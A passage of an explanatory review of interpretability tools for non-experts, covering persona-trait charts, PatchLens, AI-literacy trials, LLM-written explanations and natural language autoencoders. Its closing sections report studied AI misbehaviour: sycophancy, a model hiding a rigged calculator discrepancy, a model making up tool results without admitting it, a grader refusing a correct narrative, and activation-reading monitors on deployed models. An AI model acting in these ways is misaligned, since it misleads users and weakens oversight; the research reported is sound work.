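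The sum covers the six traits, and squaring gives large misses more weight. In the first session, the average error was between 0.6 and 0.7. Missing every trait by six points on the 20-point scale would give an error of 0.6. Participants placed traits on the correct side of zero only about 52% of the time, hardly better than chance.

The next table shows the effects in the second session as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages measured in standard deviations. Negative values mean less error.

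| Rating and the score it is compared with | Either chart against no chart | Updated against static |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat, with the initial score | −0.49 | No significant difference |
| After the chat, with the initial score | −0.34 | No significant difference |
| After the chat, with the final score | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat, with the average score | −0.36 | −0.32 |

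These effects are modest. If errors follow a bell curve, a d of −0.36 means that a randomly chosen person with a chart has a lower error than a randomly chosen person without one about 60% of the time.

The evidence that updating the chart helps is weaker than the evidence that having one helps. Only one of the four comparisons was significant (p = 0.037), and the researchers did not preregister the study. They have a good reason to emphasise that comparison, because they asked participants how the chatbot behaved over the whole conversation, which the average score matches best. The charts helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores also changed more from turn to turn.

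People with the updated chart consulted it more often than people with the static one did, but they rated their chart less clear (0.60 compared with 1.15, on a scale from −3 to +3).

The evidence that the charts reduce overconfidence is promising but limited. During the study, people without a chart raised their rating of their own ability to predict the chatbot by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.046), although they had not become noticeably better at it. People with a chart showed no such increase. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts tempered overconfidence. They may be right, but a significant rise in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differed.

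### Grading people against the chart they saw

In the experiment, participants' ratings moved closer to the activation scores, the same scores that the charts display. This result is narrower than Pataranutaporn's statement in the interview that people with the updated display become "significantly better at recognizing and anticipating changes in AI behavior".

The problem is clearest in the ratings people made before the chat. In the second session, the sunburst next to the rating form displayed the initial score, which was also the correct answer. The largest effect in the study, −0.49, therefore mostly shows that people could read the chart and were willing to believe it. That is useful to know, since data scientists often misread their own explanation tools. But a chart with wrong scores could have produced the same improvement, because the researchers would have marked the answers against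 those scores.

Karny and colleagues reply that the rating after the chat required participants to combine what they had seen across turns. The updated chart showed each turn's scores but never the average, so people could not copy the answer. Two results support this reply. If people had copied the last sunburst, the updated chart should have had its clearest advantage on the final score, but it had no significant advantage there. Copying would also have put their ratings of nearly every trait on the correct side of zero, but participants with charts were no better at this than the control group (p = 0.67).

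The reply doesn't settle the matter, because a person who mentally averages the dots on the drift panel is still relying on the chart. The result for the correct side of zero also weakens the claim that people understood the chatbot better. They got closer to the scores but no better at telling whether the chatbot was, for example, more toxic or more respectful.

Milder ratings could produce this pattern. Suppose a chatbot scores 0.2 on one trait and −0.2 on another, and a participant rates both at 0.8. Her error is 0.82. After seeing a chart with short wedges, she might decide that nothing about this chatbot is extreme and lower both ratings to 0.4. Her error falls to 0.45, but she still rates the second trait as positive when it is negative. Learning that the wedges are usually short would be enough to reduce her error.

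The effect of chatting is hard to interpret for the same reason. In the first session, participants' ratings were further from the initial score after they spent ten minutes with the chatbot. The error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-playing character. Karny and colleagues take this to mean that conversation gives people a false picture, but if the scores are a poor guide to behaviour, people's ratings should also move away from them after they have watched the behaviour.

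Suppose a participant finds a chatbot's replies kind, but its empathy score is negative at every turn. The study's formula would count it as a mistake to rate this chatbot as empathetic. The replies may only sound kind, but the score could also be wrong. If it is, a participant whose rating matched the chart would be misjudging the chatbot.

### Why the score could be wrong

The zero point is one possible source of error. The chart labels positive scores "empathetic" and negative ones "unempathetic", but neither formula necessarily puts a neutral chatbot at zero. In the three-number example, the first formula gives the average empathetic reply a score of 3 and the average cold reply a score of 0, so a chatbot halfway between them would score 1.5 and appear empathetic. With different activations, zero could fall at the warm end of the scale, and a kind chatbot would appear unempathetic on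 every turn of the conversation.

The team's test could not have detected this, because R² doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. A misplaced zero might help explain why participants did little better than chance at placing traits on the correct side of zero, though the team didn't check for one.

Opposite traits may not be two ends of a single scale, so a low score on an altruism vector may indicate a lack of altruism without indicating selfishness. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built such a vector and used it to steer a model that was dividing money with another player. Steering the model towards altruism raised its average gift in one game from $15 to as much as $55. Steering it away from altruism made it slightly more selfish at first, but stronger steering made it more generous again in two of the games.

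The team builds each vector from activations averaged over whole replies, but reads the score just before a reply begins. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) treats these as separate measurements, with the reading before the reply measuring the context and the average over the reply measuring what the model then expresses.

The validation of the second chart has the same gap. Three people rated a sample of 60 system prompts, not the chatbot's replies, and their ratings were within about one point of the intended level on a ten-point scale. Together with the high R², these ratings show that the scores track what someone has told the chatbot to be, whereas participants had to judge how it behaved.

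Other work suggests that trait vectors can track behaviour. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), scores on an "evil" vector rose along with measured evil behaviour. However, the researchers took those scores from the replies themselves, and they had trained the model to behave badly.

### An independent check

Karny and colleagues don't use the text as their standard because a chatbot may decide to give in to a user's bias without showing it in what it writes. They hope that activations will reveal such decisions. Sun and Zhang's experiments show that the worry is reasonable. When they steered a model towards forgiveness, another language model judged its replies more forgiving. But in a game where the other player had already betrayed its trust, the model sent that player less money, explaining that it wanted to rebuild confidence cautiously.

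Sun and Zhang could see the discrepancy because they measured the trait from the activations, from ratings of the text, and from the amounts of money. The chart studies need a similar second measure. The simplest would be to have several people who have never seen the charts read the 246 conversations from the second session and rate the same six traits. The researchers could then recalculate every participant's error against those ratings. If participants with charts were still more accurate, they had learned something about the chatbot, but if they were closer only to the activation scores, they had mainly learned to agree with the chart. *PERSONA* (2026), another project on trait vectors, addresses what it calls "evaluation circularity" by comparing its automated judges with human experts.

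Ratings of the text would be enough for traits like empathy or toxicity, where users care mostly about how the replies come across. For sycophancy, a test of behaviour would be better. Researchers could tell the chatbot that a correct answer is wrong, count how often it gives in, and see whether people with a chart predict that number more accurately than people without one.

It would also help to show a placebo group a chart from somebody else's conversation, with the same wedges, dots and pulsing cues. If their ratings moved towards the false chart as readily as other participants' ratings moved towards the real one, the display would be persuasive whether or not it was accurate. Karny and colleagues warn that a chatbot provider could make a product look safer by lowering the displayed level of sycophancy, and a placebo test would show how many users this could fool.

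## Tools that let beginners experiment on a language model

The personality charts gave people finished scores, and users who doubted a score could not test it. Benabdallah (2026) argues in *Interpretative Interfaces* that explaining a system is not enough to produce understanding, and proposes that non-experts should be able to follow a word through a language model's layers and alter the model's intermediate states. *PatchLens* describes a tool of the same name that does much of this in a web browser. Gwenyth Lincroft and colleagues at Northeastern University built and tested the tool, which offers non-experts two techniques from interpretability research, the logit lens and activation patching.

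### Reading an unfinished prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B, the model in the team's main examples, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Every layer updates the activation at each token's position. After the last layer, the model uses a large table of weights, with one row for each token in its vocabulary, to convert the activation into a prediction of the next token.

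Suppose an activation held only two numbers, (2, 1), and the model's vocabulary had only two words. If the weights for "Paris" were (1, 1) and those for "Rome" were (1, 0), "Paris" would score 2 + 1 = 3 and "Rome" would score 2. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities of 73% and 27%.

The logit lens takes the activation from an earlier layer, such as layer 20, and converts it into a ranking of possible next tokens, as the model normally does only after its last layer. PatchLens displays the results in a grid, with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. Each cell contains the top-ranked token, and clicking on it opens a longer list. For the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the list for "Tower" at layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third.

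These readings are approximate. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and the model may rely on information that never appears near the top of a list. Researchers have developed more elaborate versions, such as the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer (*MicroLens*, 2026). Lincroft and colleagues kept the simple version because it works on any model without extra training, and because they would have had to explain the correction to beginners even though the model itself doesn't perform it.

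### Moving an activation between prompts

Finding "Paris" in an activation does not show that the model uses it, just as TalkTuner's reading probes did not show what influenced the chatbot's answers. Activation patching tests whether an activation affects the output, and it takes three runs of the model:

1. The model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and predicts "Paris". The software saves the activation for "Tower" at layer 20.
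2. The model reads "The Colosseum is in the city of" and predicts "Rome".
3. The model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but at layer 20 the software replaces the activation for "um", the last piece of "Colosseum", with the saved one. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model now predicts "Paris".

In PatchLens, the user moves an activation from one prompt to another by dragging a cell between two grids. When the model's answer to the second prompt changes from Rome to Paris, she has shown that this activation was enough to change the answer in this prompt, because the prompt's words stayed the same.

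One patch at layer 20 does not show that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location there, or only there. The activation may have carried the landmark's identity, and later layers may have supplied the city. The same position may not matter for another pair of landmarks. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across many layers, positions and prompts, but PatchLens allows only one patch at a time to keep the idea simple.

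A patch that doesn't change the output is just as easy to misread. *MicroLens* cites evidence that models copy facts about a subject to the last token of the prompt at particular layers. Replacing the activation for "um" in a later layer might have no effect, even if the model used that token's activation in an earlier one.

### What philosophy students found difficult

Before designing PatchLens, the team held a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students ran prepared code to use the logit lens. Ten completed an exploration of their own, and nine of them found something potentially interesting. One student entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" to look for gender stereotypes. Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

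Activations have no readable form, and logit-lens results usually appear as a heat map, which ten of the 13 workshop students knew only slightly or not at all. They struggled to connect its axes with the model's layers. PatchLens therefore puts words in the cells and draws arrows between them to show how information moves forward.

Beginners also find it hard to tell a result from a malfunction. The logit lens works best when the next token is a single predictable word. A prompt that ends with a complete sentence may produce only a punctuation mark, and an extra space at the end can change the prediction. In a later pilot with ten other philosophy students, two lost confidence in PatchLens after such spaces produced misleading output. The team fixed this software fault, but a patch that correctly has no effect can look just as broken. The tool's guided activities therefore use prompts that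 the team has already checked.

The grid of words in the output also doesn't show the limits of a result. An expert knows that one prompt proves little, but the student who found "steward" was "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions". PatchLens therefore explains, beside the results, what each technique can and cannot show.

Finally, the students were used to chatbots, but the workshop used a model that continues text instead of answering. Some therefore doubted that the technique applied to their questions. Students were also confused to see the model predict a next token at every position in the prompt, because a chatbot displays only its reply. PatchLens offers much larger models and opens with a warning that they differ from chatbots. But it still lacks the system instructions, search tools and memory that shape a commercial chatbot's replies.

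### An earlier tool and its quiz

The team compared PatchLens with *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the most widely used interactive tool for learning how language models work. The website runs GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in the user's browser. It draws the flow of data through the model's parts, and users can type their own text and adjust settings. It has had more than 490,000 users.

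One setting is temperature, which people often describe as a creativity control. The software divides every token's score by the temperature before calculating the probabilities. In the two-word example, a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 73% and 27% to 62% and 38%, so the model picks the less likely word more often. A temperature of 0.5 gives 88% and 12%. Cho's team wanted users to see this for themselves, but one participant still described the settings as "how much creativity I want it to have".

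In Cho and colleagues' main experiment, 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI each studied the website, a popular blog post or a popular video, then took a seven-question quiz. The website group got 73.3% of the answers right, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for each comparison). The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the website group did but scored about as poorly as the blog group. The researchers suggest that a smooth narrative can give people an illusion of understanding.

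The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 participants, partly for failing simple questions about the material they had been assigned. Those questions differed between the groups, so the exclusions may have removed different kinds of people from each and biased the comparison. The quiz also came immediately after the lesson and did not test whether people remembered the material later or could use it.

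### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues randomly assigned 61 people without a background in AI to one of the two tools. After using it, participants answered 13 multiple-choice questions about how chatbots produce text. One asked how a chatbot without web search can cite a court case that does not exist. The correct answer was that the model predicts likely text, just as it does when its statements are true.

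| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, out of 10 | 7 | 8 |

The PatchLens group scored 1.22 points lower on the quiz than the Transformer Explainer group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.78 points lower to 0.34 points higher. Because the interval includes zero, the team does not claim that either tool taught more. The result does not show that the tools are equally good either, since the interval also includes differences large enough to matter, such as a lead for Transformer Explainer of more than a fifth of the quiz's points. The trial was too small to reliably detect differences below 2.2 points.

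Other details make the comparison harder to interpret. About a quarter of the gap comes from one question that used the word "weights", which appears in Transformer Explainer but not in PatchLens's guided lessons. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI to begin with. Nobody took the quiz beforehand, so the trial can't show how much either group learned.

The quiz covered only material that both tools could teach, so it had no questions about the logit lens or activation patching. A participant could have understood what the Colosseum experiment proves without gaining a point. The trial therefore tested whether experimenting on a model's internals teaches general facts about chatbots, not whether beginners can interpret the experiments.

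People in the PatchLens group rated their own understanding slightly higher than people in the other group rated theirs, but they answered fewer questions correctly (57%, compared with 67%). Within each group, though, people who rated themselves higher tended to score higher. It is less clear whether they knew which topics they had understood, and 15 of the 61 gave themselves the same rating on all nine topics.

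The clearest difference was that PatchLens users wrote 78 different prompts from scratch, while Transformer Explainer users wrote one. PatchLens users often adapted questions from the lessons to new subjects. After a lesson showed that the prompt is the model's only input, one participant typed, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". Another continued a lesson on false patterns with "Cats are made up of small mice" to see what the model would generate about dogs.

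The team concludes that whether people explore depends less on whether a tool lets them than on whether it has shown them what to ask. That is plausible, but some of the difference came from how the tools were designed. PatchLens displays nothing until the user runs a prompt, and every lesson suggests that users try a prompt of their own, whereas Transformer Explainer starts with a sentence already loaded. Writing more prompts also didn't raise quiz scores.

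PatchLens users reported less mental demand than Transformer Explainer users (p = 0.009), but both tools scored below 68, the usual benchmark for acceptable usability, with PatchLens at 59.1. In written comments, PatchLens users complained more about finding and operating the controls (34% against 10%), while Transformer Explainer users complained more about jargon and missing background knowledge (45% against 9%). Lincroft and colleagues take this to mean that PatchLens moved the difficulty from the material to the interface.

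The comments only partly support this reading. PatchLens users also more often had trouble understanding what the rows, layers and cells meant (38% against 24%), and those are arguably the material. Replacing numbers with words improved the display, but people still had to learn to read it. ELIA, another tool for non-experts, adds explanations written by a language model.

### When scores fall without a lesson

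An earlier experiment suggested that language models might be unusually hard to teach through interactive tools. Zhao, Michal and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Like a Scientist*, gave 605 adults an interactive tutorial, a static version of it, or no tutorial on one of four AI topics. The interactive tutorial on language models let people blank out a word in a sentence and see which words the model would put there. Average scores on language models fell in all three groups.

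Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models are less intuitive than topics such as fairness because they work with probabilities. Lincroft's team suspects that the problem was how the tutorial represented the model. Neither explanation accounts for the decline among people who saw no tutorial, though that decline was small enough to be due to chance.

A simpler possibility is that the second test was harder. According to the study's appendix, the interactive group first answered questions about software that summarises scientific papers, then questions about a lawyer who uses ChatGPT to draft a court document. If the other groups answered the questions in the same order, a harder second set could have lowered everyone's score.

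Differences between the tests could also explain some of the gains on other topics. On fairness, people with the interactive tutorial improved from 0.47 to 0.77, but people with no tutorial improved more, from 0.39 to 0.75. After adjusting for earlier scores across all topics, the researchers found no significant difference between the three groups. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think language models are an especially hard topic to teach, or that the interactive tutorials worked better than no tutorial.

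After using the interactive language-model tutorial, people nevertheless rated their general AI literacy higher, at 3.77 out of 5 compared with 3.56 before. The tutorial would have appeared successful if it had been judged only by these self-ratings.

### Does knowing how a chatbot works help people use it?

Many researchers hope that people who understand AI systems will make better decisions about when to rely on them, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests. But *From Use to Oversight* (2026) distinguishes between knowing how something works (a structural mental model) and knowing how to use it (a functional one). Most drivers, for example, know how to use their car but have only a vague idea of how it works.

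Neither PatchLens nor Transformer Explainer has been tested this way, because their evaluations ended with quizzes and questionnaires. These tools work mainly on displaying and reading, two of the five steps from model to action. The quiz results give some reason for caution about the acting step. Two of the three topics on which PatchLens users scored lowest were how a confident answer differs from a correct one and how generating an answer differs from looking it up. These are probably the most useful lessons for someone deciding whether to believe a chatbot, though the quiz had only three questions on them.

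Teaching people how a language model works can also make their decisions worse. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian school students eight mathematics puzzles with advice from ChatGPT, half of it wrong. Some students first read an explanation of how ChatGPT predicts text, what its limitations are and how to use it, while the others read only a general introduction.

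| | General introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right advice rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

The fall in overreliance could be due to chance, but the rise in underreliance was statistically significant. If the figures are taken at face value, appropriate reliance fell from 62.5% to 57.2%. The students' ability to tell correct answers from mistakes, measured by d′ from signal detection theory, also fell, from about 0.73 to 0.37. They seem to have become more suspicious without becoming better at spotting mistakes. These figures are rough because there were so few students. The full text also took only about four minutes to read.

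A longer lesson with practice gave better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, some of whom had attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, where they practised judging answers and improving prompts. Two days after the workshop, all the pupils used a chatbot to solve science problems, with suggested prompts that sometimes left out important information.

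Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the others, but did not reject significantly more of the good ones. When they used an incomplete prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately. The researchers assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils and left out 27 workshop pupils who missed the later session, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

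Brief teaching may also help people choose which questions to ask ChatGPT. In a randomised trial with 592 Australian adults, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?* tested a short animation and a set of images. Both reduced people's intention to ask riskier health questions, from 3.12 out of 5 without teaching to 2.42 with the animation and 2.69 with the images. Their intention to ask lower-risk questions did not change, so the teaching did more than make people suspicious of ChatGPT in general. The trial did not measure what people went on to ask.

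It is hard to tell how much explaining the mechanism contributed to these improvements. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of people looking for health information, a mechanistic explanation had no significant effect on trust in language models or on confidence in decisions about relying on them. Clerc's workshop combined an explanation with practice in the skills the researchers later measured, so the practice alone might have produced the improvements. A comparison group that practised for the same two hours without learning how the model works would show whether the explanation made a difference.

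## Explanations of internals written by a language model

PatchLens users still had to learn what its rows and layers meant, whereas a language model can describe results in ordinary sentences. Researchers have used language models to describe attribution scores, diagrams of a network's internals, and activations themselves. These descriptions all read smoothly, but some are much harder to check than others. Software can compare a sentence about attribution scores with the scores, but nobody has a correct description of an activation to compare the model's description with.

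### Sentences from attribution scores

*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that turns attribution scores into prose. Its Narrator, the language model GPT-4o, receives the features with the largest scores. For one house's predicted price, these were +$16,382 for a living area of 2,090 square feet and +$16,217 for a second floor of 983 square feet. In the sample output, the living space "increases the predicted house price by about $16,400" and the second floor adds about $16,200.

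The Grader, which also uses GPT-4o, compares the narrative with the scores. A narrative counts as accurate if every value, contribution and direction it gives is correct, even if it omits some features. To be complete, it must mention every feature, with its value and direction. A correct sentence about the living space alone would be accurate but incomplete. Early versions of the Grader often missed a wrong direction when the number was right.

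The final version agreed with human labels on 48 of 50 narratives for accuracy, and caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate ones. But the team had revised the Grader's instructions until it did well on these same 50 narratives, so it may do worse on new ones. The team then had it grade narratives from several versions of the Narrator, with these average scores out of 4:

| Narrator | Accuracy | Completeness | Fluency | Conciseness |
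|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no sample narratives | 4.00 | 4.00 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, one handwritten sample | 3.29 | 3.51 | 3.62 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o, one handwritten and three generated samples | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.70 | 3.73 |
| Mistral-7B, three samples | 0.98 | 1.64 | 3.91 | 3.81 |

Without samples to imitate, GPT-4o wrote correct but long-winded narratives. Mistral-7B, a much smaller model that an organisation could run on its own computers, wrote more fluently but got most of the content wrong. A reader who saw only the prose would have no reason to prefer GPT-4o's.

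Some low scores were due to Grader errors. The Grader rejected a correct narrative about a poisonous mushroom, possibly because its safety training made it cautious. In the two best settings, it gave every narrative in one set about malware zero for accuracy, apparently because it could not tell whether a file was "larger" without knowing the size of other files. The Narrator didn't have those sizes either, so "larger" was a guess that readers could easily have taken for a fact.

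Zytek and colleagues suggest using the Grader as a filter, so that users see the ordinary chart whenever a narrative fails. They would also like future narratives to explain why a feature matters, for example that older houses sell for more because they were built with better materials. Most readers want to know this, but attribution scores don't contain such reasons. The language model would be adding a plausible cause from its general knowledge, which the price model may not have learned.

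### Convincing prose and better decisions

*Explingo* reports no test with readers, but *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (2023) does. Over 90% of a general audience found its narratives based on attribution scores convincing. In a credit-scoring test, people given narratives also answered significantly more comprehension questions correctly than people who saw only the scores. Narratives therefore seem to help with the reading step.

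It is less clear that these explanations help people act. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Three quarters also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The narratives were GPT-4o's own stated reasons, so there were no attribution scores to check them against.

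The narratives did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.44), but people followed the AI more often with a neutral narrative than with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. Narratives written to be extremely persuasive did not raise reliance further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Asking a language model for a neutral tone is therefore a weak safeguard against overreliance.

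### Captions for diagrams of a network

ELIA, a web application by Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, adds captions to three kinds of diagram. They all describe OLMo-2, an openly available language model. For the prompt "The capital of France is", a user would see:

- a heat map of how strongly each word in the prompt influenced each word of the output, with "France" scoring highest;
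- a plot of function vectors, which are average activations for prompts that set the same kind of task, with this prompt close to "country capitals";
- a circuit-tracing graph, which breaks each layer's activations into simpler features and shows how they influence one another, from grammar in the early layers to geography in the late ones.

Qwen2.5-VL, a larger model that can read images, writes a caption for each diagram, using the diagram and a summary of its main numbers. ELIA then splits the caption into separate claims. A program compares the numerical claims with the data, and Qwen itself judges the more abstract ones. The checks confirmed about 89% of the claims about heat maps and over 96% of the claims about the other diagrams.

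The checks on abstract claims are weaker than these figures suggest. One caption described a full stop, "The" and "of" as pivotal in shaping the output. The checker found this plausible because such words contribute to grammar and coherence. But they do that in almost any sentence, so the checker's reasoning is not evidence of what OLMo-2 did with this one. Qwen had also written the feature labels in the circuit graph, so a bad label could pass into the caption unnoticed.

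Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. Each spent about an hour using all three pages and answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and scores was not significant (0.30, p = 0.23), and the researchers conclude that the captions helped close the gap between novices and experts.

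The study can't show this, because everyone had the captions. The questions may simply have been easy. With only 18 people, the correlation had to reach about 0.47 to be significant, so the study could have missed a real advantage for experts. Participants also often relied on explanations from the person running the session, which users at home would not have.

The captions also did not make up for a confusing display. Participants gave the heat map a median of 3 out of 5 for ease of use, and the main circuit graph often overwhelmed them. They much preferred a three-dimensional plot of the function vectors, which they rated 5 for clarity.

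### From an activation to text and back

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders do without a diagram. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. The verbaliser receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, whereas the logit lens would give a list of single words. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ:

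loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation, and training favours the ones that lead to the best reconstructions. The team reports the result as the share of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The variance explained would be 0 for a reconstructor that ignored the text and always returned the average, and 1 for a perfect one. Suppose an activation had only two numbers and was (0.6, 0.8) before a rhyme with "rabbit" and (0.8, 0.6) before one with "mouse". The average is (0.7, 0.7), and its squared distance from each activation is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the reconstructions are (0.65, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.65), each has a squared error of 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The variance explained is then 1 − 0.005/0.02 = 0.75.

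The autoencoders for Claude scored 0.6 to 0.8, so they lost 20% to 40% of the variation by passing it through text. The loss doesn't reward truth or readability, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that three quarters of the sentences are true.

The readable style comes from an earlier stage of training, in which another Claude model read snippets of text and listed its guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" where each snippet stopped. The verbaliser learned to write similar notes from activations, and this stage alone brought the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4. The researchers acknowledge that imitating another model's guesses introduces unknown biases.

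Training could also have produced a private code in the explanations that only the reconstructor could use. To test for this, the team paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

### Changing a rabbit into a mouse

The team also tested whether an explanation describes something that affects the model's output. It gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The explanation of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit several times, before Claude had produced any of the second line. The researchers then changed the rhyme by editing the explanation:

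1. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese".
2. The reconstructor turned the original and edited explanations into two activations. Subtracting the first from the second gave a direction, Δ.
3. They added this direction to Claude's activation at the line break, with a strength α, and let Claude continue.

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

In the two-number example, Δ = (0.75, 0.65) − (0.65, 0.75) = (0.1, −0.1). When α is 0.5, the rabbit activation (0.6, 0.8) becomes about (0.95, 0.45), which is past the mouse activation.

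When the edit was strong enough, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers suggest that the plan for the rhyme may be spread over several positions or matter most at another layer.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the direction may only have made that word more likely. A second experiment provides better evidence because its edit did not include the answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt included a promised reward for even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and steered Claude accordingly, odd numbers became much more common. However, the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to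 occur through Claude's public interface.

### True themes and false details

The rabbit explanation also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Researchers call such fluent but false statements confabulations. The edit could still work because it depended on the rabbit, not the jacket.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations are more reliable about themes than about details. One explanation correctly identified a text's subject as Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur in the explanations of neighbouring words are also more likely to be true. Specialists therefore read many explanations, look for what they have in common, and test it by another method before believing it.

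In one test, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the generated explanation of its activations at that point referred to deception. The explanations just before it did not, so the researchers concluded that the activations reflected the mismatch rather than a plan to deceive. A separate analysis of the network's features supported part of this account by showing that Claude had worked out 491 before it used the tool. A lay reader who read only the explanation for that one word could reasonably have concluded that Claude was lying.

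An interface could do some of the specialist's work by showing only claims that recur in the explanations of, say, ten neighbouring words. This would take a lot of compute, because each explanation is hundreds of words long. Even then, a repeated claim could be false. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar way to check claims about what the model was computing, which are the reason for using the tool.

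Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem lies in the training goal. A good reconstruction shows that an explanation contains enough information to identify the activation, but the explanation may still describe the activation incorrectly. Similarly, "the man drinking champagne" may lead someone to the right guest at a party even if his glass contains sparkling water.

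The experiments with edited explanations partly answer this objection by showing that some of the content affects the model's behaviour. Removing true claims also damages reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference is too noisy to identify which claims are false. Confabulation did not decline as the reconstructions improved. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) worked with other models and changed the goal from reproducing one activation to modelling all the activations that would fit an explanation. This limited the growth of confabulation during training.

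Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims directly. Using this reward in a short final phase of training substantially improved the accuracy of claims about the text, but using it throughout training made the explanations vague and hedged. The reward covered only claims that a judge could check, so greater accuracy about the text doesn't guarantee greater accuracy about the model.

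### Easy to read and hard to doubt

Fluent text is the easiest kind of explanation to read, but it gives the fewest signs of error. Clinicians could see that the colour on Jabbour's heat maps was on the bones instead of the lungs, but an invented detail in a paragraph looks the same as a true one. It may also make the paragraph more convincing, since people often take specific details as a sign of knowledge.

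These explanations still give non-experts more access to a model's internals. Anthropic helped set up a public website where anyone can read them for several open models without learning technical concepts such as layers. The explanations can also contain warnings that a chatbot's answer leaves out. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model clerical tasks with a broken tool, and kept the cases where it made up a result without admitting it. Some explanations of its activations contained phrases such as "mock license records", which would give a user a good reason to check the answer.

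Prose explanations also encourage users to ask follow-up questions. Software that shows attribution scores could answer "What if the house had no second floor?" by running the price model again, but questions about activations have to be answered by another language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such question-answering models and found that simple rewording could shift their test scores by 10%. They also found these models' confabulations harder to recognise than the verbaliser's, because a question suggests what a plausible answer would be. If a user asks whether the chatbot thinks she is Russian, her question may influence a "yes" more than the activation does.

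The activations may not contain the answers to some questions. For example, someone who gets a wrong answer may want to know whether her own misleading hint caused it. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with multiple-choice questions, and none of their improvements made the explanations better at identifying when a hint had changed the answer. They cite a study in which several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the conversation alone at predicting how a change to the prompt would affect the model.

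Specialists now use these tools, but with limited trust. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic increasingly needs them because its newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

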